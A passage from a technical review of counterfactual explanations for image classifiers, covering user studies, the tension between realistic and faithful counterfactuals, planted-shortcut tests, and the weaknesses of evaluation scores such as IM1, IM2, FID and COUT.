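On MNIST, the students' edits were significantly larger than those of CEM, the prototype method and the search by Wachter and colleagues, under both L1 and L2. REVISE, which redraws the whole image, changed more than the students under L1 and about as much under L2. Students given the "smallest possible" instruction made significantly smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the methods did, presumably again except for REVISE. Results on the sketches were much the same, although REVISE failed on many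 of them.

Delaney and colleagues then measured how well each image represented its new class. The table gives four of their scores, with MNIST first and QuickDraw second:

- Confidence is the average probability of the target class over repeated runs with random parts of the classifier switched off.
- IM1 is the ratio of reproduction errors defined earlier, and lower is better.
- The density score compares how crowded the data are around an image and around its neighbours, in pixel space. Higher is better.
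- For the substitution score, a simple classifier learns from the counterfactual images alone and then labels the whole test set. A score of 100% would match its accuracy after learning from well-chosen real images.

| Source of the images | Confidence | IM1 | Density score | Substitution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 / 0.34 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 42.7% / 41.3% |
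| CEM | 0.59 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 43.2% / 41.5% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 / 0.31 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 49.3% / 45.9% |
| REVISE | 0.33 / 0.16 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 45.8% / 49.4% |
| Students | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 50.1% / 56.0% |

The classifier is much more confident in the students' images than in the methods' images, but this partly repeats the finding that the students' images lie farther from the decision boundary. Most of their other leads are small. On MNIST, their substitution score is less than a percentage point above that of the prototype method. REVISE has the best density score on both datasets and the best IM1 on QuickDraw, although the classifier is least confident in its images. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's counterfactuals are much more representative of the new class than the methods' are, but only some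 of these scores show such a large difference.

Their last comparison was with prototypes, real images chosen to represent each class. They measured similarity with a score called Grad-Cos:

k(A, B) = ∇ℓ(A) · ∇ℓ(B) / (‖∇ℓ(A)‖ ‖∇ℓ(B)‖)

∇ℓ(A) is how the classifier's error on image A would change with each of its weights. The score is close to 1 if training on A would adjust the weights in the same way as training on B. On both datasets, the students' images were more similar to the prototypes of the target class than any method's images.

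When the classifier misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades in their sketches, whereas the methods changed a few pixels imperceptibly or, in the case of REVISE, found no counterfactual. People also completed an unfinished pizza. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for minimal differences, but in meaningful features rather than pixels, and that they also consider what the new class looks like.

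### What the drawings can't settle

Delaney and colleagues also write that people prefer counterfactuals based on prototypes, but their task doesn't support so general a claim. The students were correcting bad drawings, and the target was always the class the image already belonged to. When the classifier took a badly written five for a three, for example, a more typical five was a better drawing of the same digit. Most counterfactual explanations instead change the class, such as by turning a good five into another digit. Making the result typical then means replacing more of what the image shows, and people might not want to change it that much.

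The students also seem to have had no way of finding the decision boundary, since Delaney and colleagues describe no feedback from the classifier during editing. A student who wanted the smallest sufficient change would have had to guess, and a clearly drawn five was the safest guess. The methods, by contrast, could query the classifier while generating an image. A pen and eraser are also poorly suited to making faint changes across a whole image. Both limits would have made the students' edits larger even if they put as much weight on closeness as any algorithm does.

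Averaging the edits can't explain the large distances, because the average image is no farther from the original than the edits are on average. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, so it may have made the students' images look more typical than they were.

More importantly, nobody asked the students what the classifier relied on. Someone who adds rotor blades is using what they know about helicopters, and would probably draw the same blades for any classifier that made this mistake. The study is good evidence that people don't minimise pixel distance when they edit images, even when they try to change little, but much weaker evidence that typical images would help them understand a classifier.

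### What helps people who receive an explanation

An earlier experiment on QuickDraw's website also favoured examples of the intended class. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 people whose drawings a program tried to recognise. When it failed to recognise an avocado, for instance, some users saw other people's drawings of avocados, and some saw similar drawings from other classes, such as pears. Those who saw the intended class felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Seeing drawings from other classes did not always improve people's opinions, possibly because these drawings revealed the system's limitations and surprised users. Delaney and colleagues add that users could see examples from three other classes at once, which may have confused them.

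These measure how people felt. If a system has real limitations, an explanation that lowers someone's opinion of it may have worked well.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual directly in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, and the results favoured the nearest ones. People played a game in which they fed five kinds of plant to a group of imaginary aliens and tried to make the group grow. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. After every two rounds, players saw diets that would have worked better than their own. One group of players saw the nearest such diets, while the other saw only diets from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues call plausible counterfactuals.

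They expected the plausible diets to help more. But among the 74 players whose data they kept, those who saw the nearest diets had significantly more aliens in the last two of the twelve rounds. The gap was about 1.1 standard deviations in the final round, though the difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups gave similar answers when asked how useful the explanations were. Delaney and colleagues cite this study as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual, which is consistent with the survey answers but not with the game results.

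The better players were no better at identifying which plants mattered. They classified 2.9 of the five plants correctly on average, which was not significantly different from the other group's 3.2. Random guessing would give 2.5. So the nearest counterfactuals helped people play better but did not help them identify which plants the model relied on.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that beginners didn't know what a normal alien diet was, so a diet from the training data seemed no more plausible to them than any other. People do know what the digit three normally looks like, so the result may not carry over to images. Also, a diet from the training data is realistic but not necessarily typical of successful diets.

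A counterfactual can be both near and meaningful. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) looks for the smallest set of concepts, such as a zebra's stripes or a dog's pointed ears, that would have to be added or removed to change the classifier's answer. It therefore measures distance by the number of concepts changed. In the paper's user study, people who had seen these explanations matched the classifier's answers on test images more often than people who had seen explanations from CEM or from Goyal and colleagues' method.

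The groups were too small to establish this. Delaney and colleagues point out that Akula and colleagues divided 20 experts and 60 non-experts among ten conditions, which left two experts and six non-experts per condition, with five test images each.

### Finding out what the classifier relies on

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* asked 240 people to judge which attributes mattered to a classifier. The classifier distinguished two kinds of computer-generated animal, mainly by the position of their legs. The researchers had found that changing only the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for changing only the colour and 3.9% for changing only the shape of the animal's blocks.

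Some participants saw counterfactuals, and others saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. The two groups did about equally well, although counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify. A method therefore has to do better than a sorted set of ordinary images to justify its added complexity, and many of the studies in the previous sections don't include that comparison.

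The counterfactuals in this experiment also avoided the choice between a near image and a typical one. Each row of pictures showed one animal changing as the score changed, so a viewer could see small and large changes together. The pictures came from an invertible network, which can turn its features z back into an image exactly. Adding αw to the features, where w is the vector of weights in the final linear step, raises the score by α‖w‖². *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) similarly uses an animation to show two radiologists how an X-ray turns into its counterfactual. The radiologists had to judge whether each of 240 predictions was correct, and half were not, which is a more demanding test of an explanation than asking whether it looks convincing.

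People sometimes learn more about a classifier from changes that do not come from it. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) asked people to predict how well a vision model would perform on unseen images. They predicted better with counterfactual examples than with no examples, but the improvement was not significant when the model's attention values determined which objects to remove. The best generated images relied on people's annotations of where to look.

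More recent studies with people have often measured something else, such as how real the images look. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explored how 24 people used explanations of bird photographs, including counterfactual ones, but the explanations were mock-ups. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal images from real ones. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) had six radiologists assess 100 generated images. In a separate blind review, real mammograms often received middling marks for realism too, so a middling mark alone is weak evidence that a counterfactual looks fake. Specialists can also confirm that an image looks real without learning anything about the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* leaves to future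 work whether clinicians find its images useful for checking a model.

### Debugging, teaching and contesting

Unnecessary differences mislead a developer who is looking for a classifier's mistakes. This favours counterfactuals with small changes, but not necessarily small pixel distances. In 2025, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of a square against a background so that it learned to rely on the background's brightness. The background covers far more pixels than the square, and existing methods tended to change the square instead, which would have led a developer to look in the wrong place.

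They also simulated the debugging itself. A program with perfect knowledge of the data inspected the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data, and the classifier then learned from the corrected data. The score is the share of errors that this removed:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

On the squares, their method reached a gain of 93.4%. The gain fell to 68.7% without the parts that keep changes sparse, and to 32.8% without the restriction to realistic images. The simulated developer therefore needed changes that were both sparse and realistic. A real developer might also misread an image, which the simulation doesn't allow for.

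When a counterfactual is used for teaching, explaining the class matters more than explaining the classifier. A beginner who has never seen a red-faced cormorant needs a clear example of one, and a bird that a classifier barely accepts as a cormorant could mislead them. The drawings that Delaney and colleagues collected are most relevant here, because the students were in effect showing a program what a good five looks like. Limited changes can still help once a learner has a typical example, and Goyal and colleagues combined the two in their teaching experiment by marking the decisive regions in real photographs.

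When someone contests a decision, the nearest counterfactual can serve as evidence. If changing only the recorded gender reverses a bank's refusal, the applicant has grounds for complaint. A typical successful application could not provide those grounds because it differs in too many other ways. The nearest counterfactual is less useful to an applicant who would rather meet the bank's requirements, because a target just over the boundary leaves no margin for error.

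In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues asked 252 people to imagine they were loan applicants. Some saw a single set of values that would have got the loan approved, and others saw ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. Those who saw ranges answered questions about the system more accurately and with more confidence. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues that closeness should reflect how much effort the user thinks each change would take. The paper includes a two-day study of 41 people in realistic credit scenarios.

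This advice suits loans better than images. A patient who disputes the classification of a scan can't improve the scan to meet a target, but could show that the classification depends on something irrelevant, such as text in the corner. The most useful counterfactual for that purpose changes only that text.

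## Do realistic counterfactuals still show what the classifier uses?

If a classifier relies on text in the corner of a scan, a counterfactual method that requires realistic images may change other parts of the scan as well, or leave the text unchanged because its generator cannot draw it. The result could look realistic and get the new label, yet lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the classifier relies on.

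### A watermark that comes with snow

Suppose a classifier tells huskies from wolves using only the bottom right corner of the image, because its wolf photographs came from an agency that puts a watermark there and works mostly in winter. Of the 1,000 photographs used to train a generator, 400 have both a watermark and snow, 10 have only a watermark, 90 have only snow and 500 have neither. The query image shows a husky on grass, without a watermark. The search minimises the sum of the distance from the query and −log p, where p is the share of photographs with that combination of watermark and snow. The distances in this example are invented.

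| Change | Distance | −log p | Total | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1 | 4.61 | 5.61 | wolf |
| Snow | 3 | 2.41 | 5.41 | husky |
| Watermark and snow | 4 | 0.92 | 4.92 | wolf |

The search returns the photograph with both changes. Adding snow alone would not have changed the classifier's answer, but a user will probably conclude that the classifier relies on snow, because the snow fills half the picture and the watermark is a small grey mark. If the realism term had half the weight, the search would return the photograph with only the watermark, which would have a total of 3.30, compared with 4.46 for the photograph with both changes.

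A generator can also hide the true reason completely. If its training photographs had no watermarks, it could not add one, and the search might fail, so the user would at least have a warning. If the classifier also gave a little weight to coat colour, the search might instead return a husky with a darker coat. That would be worse, because the user would see a real but minor influence on the classifier and have no warning that the main one was missing. Similarly, ACE's denoising filter removes faint patterns by design, so its images can't show that a classifier depends on them.

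### When realism is the right requirement

This worry may not matter to people who use the classifier only on images that actually occur. In this agency's archive, watermarks and snow nearly always appear together, so the image with both is a fair guide to which photographs the classifier will label as wolves.

The reply works for predicting labels within one collection. It fails when a developer moves the classifier to another collection, where watermarks may appear on summer photographs. It also fails when someone contests a decision and needs to know its cause. Invisible features also matter if an attacker can add them. They can be common in ordinary images too, since a scanner may leave the same faint pattern on everything it produces.

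Much depends on whether "realistic" means possible or probable. Photographs with a watermark and no snow are unusual but do exist. A rule that accepted any combination with a share above 0.5% would allow such a photograph, and the search would then choose it as the nearest. Rewarding higher and higher probability makes the search add snow.

Some methods try to keep such accompanying features fixed. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* describes a method meant to avoid unwanted changes to spurious factors, which are features that merely happen to occur with a class. This could keep snow out of the counterfactual. But the watermark is also spurious, and if the method left it unchanged too, the counterfactual would not show the only feature the classifier uses.

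### Comparing a counterfactual with what the classifier has learned

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a handwritten 9 that three methods turn into a "7". Wachter and colleagues' search returns an image almost identical to the original, a second method returns something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returns a believable 7. The classifier gives all three a high probability of being a 7, so these probabilities can't show which image is the most faithful.

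They call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the target class. To find out what that is, they generate images from the classifier itself. They start with a random image and repeatedly apply

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ | y′) + ε rⱼ

Here ε is the step size and rⱼ is random noise. The energy E is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class y′, so each step tends to raise that score. (The printed formula leaves out the gradient sign ∇.) Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance from these generated images, and implausibility is its average distance from real images of the target class.

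Their own method, ECCCo, penalises high energy and uncertain predictions instead of using a generator. For a simple network on MNIST, ECCCo had an unfaithfulness of 0.243, compared with 0.248 for REVISE, but its implausibility was worse, at 0.420 against 0.301. With a better network, the two methods tied on unfaithfulness. The differences in unfaithfulness on MNIST are too small to show that REVISE's generator makes its explanations misleading.

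A table of house prices gave clearer results. For ordinary networks, ECCCo was more faithful than REVISE (3.69 against 3.96, where lower is better) but much less plausible (1.94 against 0.58). For networks that had also learned to model the data, the two methods were about equally faithful (1.40 and 1.39) and similarly plausible. This supports the idea that realism and faithfulness conflict mainly when the classifier has learned something unrealistic.

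The unfaithfulness score would not help much with the watermark, though, because images generated from that classifier would have something like a watermark in the corner and arbitrary content elsewhere. Adding snow could bring a photograph closer to these images or move it further away, depending on that content.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test this more directly by building a dataset in which they know what predicts the label. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses FakeMNIST, which gives every handwritten digit a random new label and marks that label in a row of ten pixels in the top left corner. The digit doesn't predict the label, so a good counterfactual should change only the corner.

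To check this, they trained one extra classifier on the planted labels and another on the digits, and measured how much each one's output changed:

LVS = average of JS(o(x), o(x′))

Here o is the extra classifier's list of class probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical. The label variation score (LVS) should be high for the planted labels and zero for the digits. A method based on an invertible network achieved this. Wachter and colleagues' search and the prototype method changed the digits as well as the planted labels, and had less effect on the planted labels than the invertible network method did.

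The comparison is not quite fair, because the invertible network was also the classifier being explained, while the other two methods explained an ordinary network. FakeMNIST also leaves out the hardest part of the watermark case. Its digits are independent of the labels, so there is no accompanying feature, such as snow, for a generator to learn.

In 2025, Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts in more realistic images. They added a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling, and chose tissue slides so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. To see whether a flip depended on quirks of the classifier's weights, they used distillation, training a second network from a different random start to imitate the classifier. They counted how many of the successful counterfactuals also changed the distilled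 copy's answer. The last column gives the gain, the share of errors removed by correcting the classifier, as in their experiment with squares.

| Shortcut | Method | Flip rate | Flips shared by the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on faces | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Tag on faces | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Tag on faces | FastDiME, a faster DiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| Tag on faces | SCE, their own method | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
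| Hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| Hospital | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Hospital | SCE, their own method | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME flipped most decisions in both tests, but its images were almost useless for correcting the classifiers. On faces without the tag, 91% of its flips had also occurred in the copy. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep images realistic, so this kind of realism did not ensure useful explanations. Bender and colleagues argue that even among realistic images, a classifier's output can have small, unrepresentative bumps that a search for counterfactuals can exploit.

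A flip caused by such a bump is faithful for that single image, since the classifier did respond to the change. But a developer would learn little from it about how the classifier treats most faces.

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) searches with the gradient of a smoother, distilled copy of the classifier and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. It then looks for a second counterfactual that is not allowed to repeat the first one's changes. For blond hair, this showed that either hair colour or features associated with gender could change the label. In the watermark case, forbidding a second watermark would also be informative, because the prediction would then not change however much snow was added. SCE has an advantage in the table because it searches with one distilled copy and the test uses another.

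The clearest evidence about faithfulness came from the squares, where existing methods tended to change the wrong feature. Bender and colleagues compared how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often the background dominated the classifier's decision. A score of 100 means the two frequencies match. DiME scored 0, FastDiME 7, ACE 37 and SCE 104.

### What correcting a classifier can prove

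Gain is attractive because the final measurement uses real images. In Bender and colleagues' 2026 version of the procedure, a teacher inspects each counterfactual and discards it if the feature that should decide the class has changed. If only a spurious feature has changed, the image is added to the training data with its original label, so that the classifier learns to ignore that feature.

Researchers call a counterfactual "false" when the image does not really belong to the new class. The name can mislead, because such an image may still show exactly what the classifier uses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows one in which a face remains unsmiling and only a watermark becomes more opaque.

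But a method can have a high gain even when few of its images are faithful. In the 2026 tests on squares, which followed a changed protocol, DiME's gain rose to 69.1% from 9.3% the year before, and FastDiME's rose to 66.3% from −3.3%. Yet DiME produced a flip that the distilled copy shared for only 8.0% of the query images, and FastDiME for only 6.9%. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable images may be enough to correct a classifier on a simple dataset. The 2026 procedure also discards images that don't flip the classifier or that look unlike the data, which may have helped these methods.

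They also claim that meaningless changes can't raise the gain, because such changes teach the classifier nothing. This seems too strong, since adding altered images with their original labels can also make a classifier more resistant to adversarial examples. That could improve its accuracy on some tests without revealing the shortcut to anyone.

### Scores that reward dim images and near-copies

Most studies have no planted shortcut and rely on scores instead. Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two such scores, IM1 and IM2, which use autoencoders and are meant to measure how well an image fits its new class. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that both can give good scores to the wrong images.

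IM1 divides the reproduction error of an autoencoder trained on the new class by that of one trained on the old class. Some classes are easier to reproduce than others, so the choice of target class affects the score. When a 1 became a 7, it scored about twice as well as when it became a 0, although the two images looked equally realistic. On photographs of faces, an autoencoder trained on one class may reproduce the other almost as well, so the ratio stays near 1 whichever method made the image. It was 0.98 for the search of Wachter and colleagues, 0.99 for the prototype method and 1.03 for the invertible network, although the invertible network's images were by far the most realistic.

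An image can get a better IM2 score just by being darker, because the numerator is a squared difference between two reproductions of the image, while the denominator is the plain sum of its pixel values. If halving the image's brightness also halves the brightness of both reproductions, the numerator falls to a quarter and the denominator to a half, so the score improves by half. Hvilshøj and colleagues found a nearly black image that scored better than a recognisable 8. They did not test blurring, which may have a similar effect because autoencoders usually reproduce smooth images more easily than sharp ones.

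IM2 also depends on the brightness scale. Multiplied by 100, it was 0.53 for the prototype method on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1.47 for the invertible network on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who took these numbers from two different papers would wrongly conclude that the prototype method did better, when the invertible network did better whenever both used the same scale.

FID is biased towards barely changed images because researchers usually compute it against the originals. A method that returned every query image unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. Suppose FID used one feature, the strength of a smile, with the same spread in the original and altered images. It would equal the squared difference between the two averages. If the query faces averaged 0, barely altered faces that averaged 0.1 would score 0.01, while convincing smiles that averaged 2 would score 4. FID would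 penalise the change that the user asked for, unless the test also included enough changes in the opposite direction to balance it.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that this bias is strong. The usual remedy, sFID, removes the advantage of copying the same pixels, but near-copies still score well because they resemble any other sample of untouched photographs.

FID can fail to show whether counterfactuals reach their target class. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 99% of the images made for AlexNet reached their target class, and their FID was 1.16. For another network, RandomNet, none did, and the FID was 1.18. When Hvilshøj and colleagues used a version of FID based on a small classifier's features, the problem appeared on MNIST but not on faces. On MNIST, the faint changes from the search of Wachter and colleagues scored better than the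 invertible network's clear digits (24.9 against 37.9), but on faces the invertible network scored better (98 against 206).

### Following the classifier through the change

COUT takes the classifier's behaviour into account. It compares the query with the counterfactual, ranks the pixels by how much they changed, and copies them into the query in batches, starting with the largest changes. After each batch, the classifier gives its probabilities for the original class y and the target class y′. The score is

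COUT = A(y′) − A(y)

where A is the area under a class's probability curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. COUT therefore runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the first few changes are enough to switch the class.

In the watermark case, suppose there are four batches and the probability of "wolf" jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the watermark is added. If the watermark is the only change, it is added in the first batch, so the areas are 0.8 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "husky", and COUT is 0.6. Now suppose the counterfactual also adds snow. If replacing dark grass with white changes those pixels more than the pale watermark does, the watermark is added last and COUT falls to −0.6, so the score reflects the irrelevant snow. But if the watermark is bright enough to be added first, COUT is 0.6 even with the snow.

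COUT also depends on the same classifier that guided the search, so a strong one-pixel attack could score very well. On the smile task described earlier, Jeanneret and colleagues report a COUT of 0.78 for ACE with L1, 0.62 for ACE with L2 and 0.53 for DiME. ACE's higher scores suggest that fewer of its changes were superfluous, but not that the changes were meaningful.

S³, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced for images other than faces, measures closeness without using the classifier at all. A network called SimSiam, trained on images without labels, encodes the query and the counterfactual, and S³ is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings:

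S³ = cos(e(x), e(x′))

It would probably score the watermark alone higher than the watermark with snow, which is the right order here. But it would also give a very high score to a copy with invisible speckle.

### What a second classifier can settle

The flip rate has the same weakness as COUT, because adversarial images flip decisions too. A second classifier that was not used in the search can detect many of these images. In tests on faces by Hvilshøj and colleagues, the prototype method changed 81% of decisions, but a second classifier's output matched only 33% of the new labels. For the invertible network, the figures were 99% and 90%. The prototype method ran with default settings, so better settings might have improved its results.

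The meaning of agreement depends on how the second classifier was trained. A distilled copy imitates the classifier, including its shortcuts. An independent classifier trained on reliable labels, often called an oracle, shows whether the image belongs to the new class. The classifier being explained would label all of the following images of the husky "wolf".

| Change to the husky photograph | Likely answer of a distilled copy | Likely answer of an oracle |
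|---|---|---|
| Invisible speckle | husky | husky |
| Watermark | wolf | husky |
| Watermark and snow | wolf | husky |
| Watermark, and the husky redrawn as a wolf | wolf | wolf |

The distilled copy rejects the speckle and accepts the watermark, as it should. The oracle rejects the watermark, although it is the most faithful of the four explanations, and accepts only the image in which the generator has redrawn the whole animal. An oracle can therefore help show whether a counterfactual fools the classifier or really changes the class, but its agreement does not show that the explanation is faithful. Neither the distilled copy nor the oracle can distinguish the watermark from the watermark with snow.

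A second classifier can also be wrong. When Hvilshøj and colleagues retrained their oracle with a different brightness scale, its agreement with the same counterfactuals, generated with Wachter and colleagues' search, fell from 73% to 48%. Some meaningless patterns also fool many networks at once. In the 2026 tests on hair colour, 96.5% of SCE's flips also flipped the distilled copy's prediction, but Bender and colleagues found that many of the images had mask-like shapes and textures that no longer looked like a face.

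Extra classifiers can instead detect particular side effects. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) feeds the counterfactuals made for one classifier to others that detect different attributes, and checks which predictions change together. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) trains a separate classifier to detect a known shortcut in medical images and measures how much its prediction changes. If a generator changed both the snow and the watermark in an image, either approach would reveal both changes, given a detector for each, but not which one affected the original classifier's prediction.

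### Testing one change at a time

To find out which change mattered, someone has to add the snow and the watermark separately and test each image on the classifier being explained. Limiting the change to one region can separate the two, but only if the user already suspects the corner.

DiDAE (Bender et al., 2026) tries to automatically find features that the classifier being explained may use. It starts with a dictionary of visual features that another network has already learned, changes one feature at a time and turns the result into an image. A change counts only if it alters the classifier's prediction and a check against the dictionary confirms that the intended feature changed.

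One test of DiDAE used images that each contained several three-digit numbers. The classifier was meant to detect 128, but 713 usually appeared alongside it in the training data. DiDAE ranked these two numbers first and second out of about 1,000 features, and no other feature had a confirmed flip. Another test used training photographs chosen so that fireboats always had a water jet and lifeboats never did. DiDAE ranked the water jet first, with 92 confirmed flips. Another feature had 309 predicted flips before the images were made, but only 4 of them were confirmed.

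After a correction aimed at the jet and two other features judged spurious, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. One would expect this if the classifier had relied on the jet.

The results were harder to interpret when nobody had planted the shortcut. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, DiDAE identified railway tracks as a spurious feature, with 40 confirmed flips. But many of the images replaced the scene with a view down an empty railway line, often with no railway car, rather than just adding tracks. The check confirms that the intended feature changed, but not that everything else stayed the same, so the missing car may have influenced the classifier as much as the tracks did.
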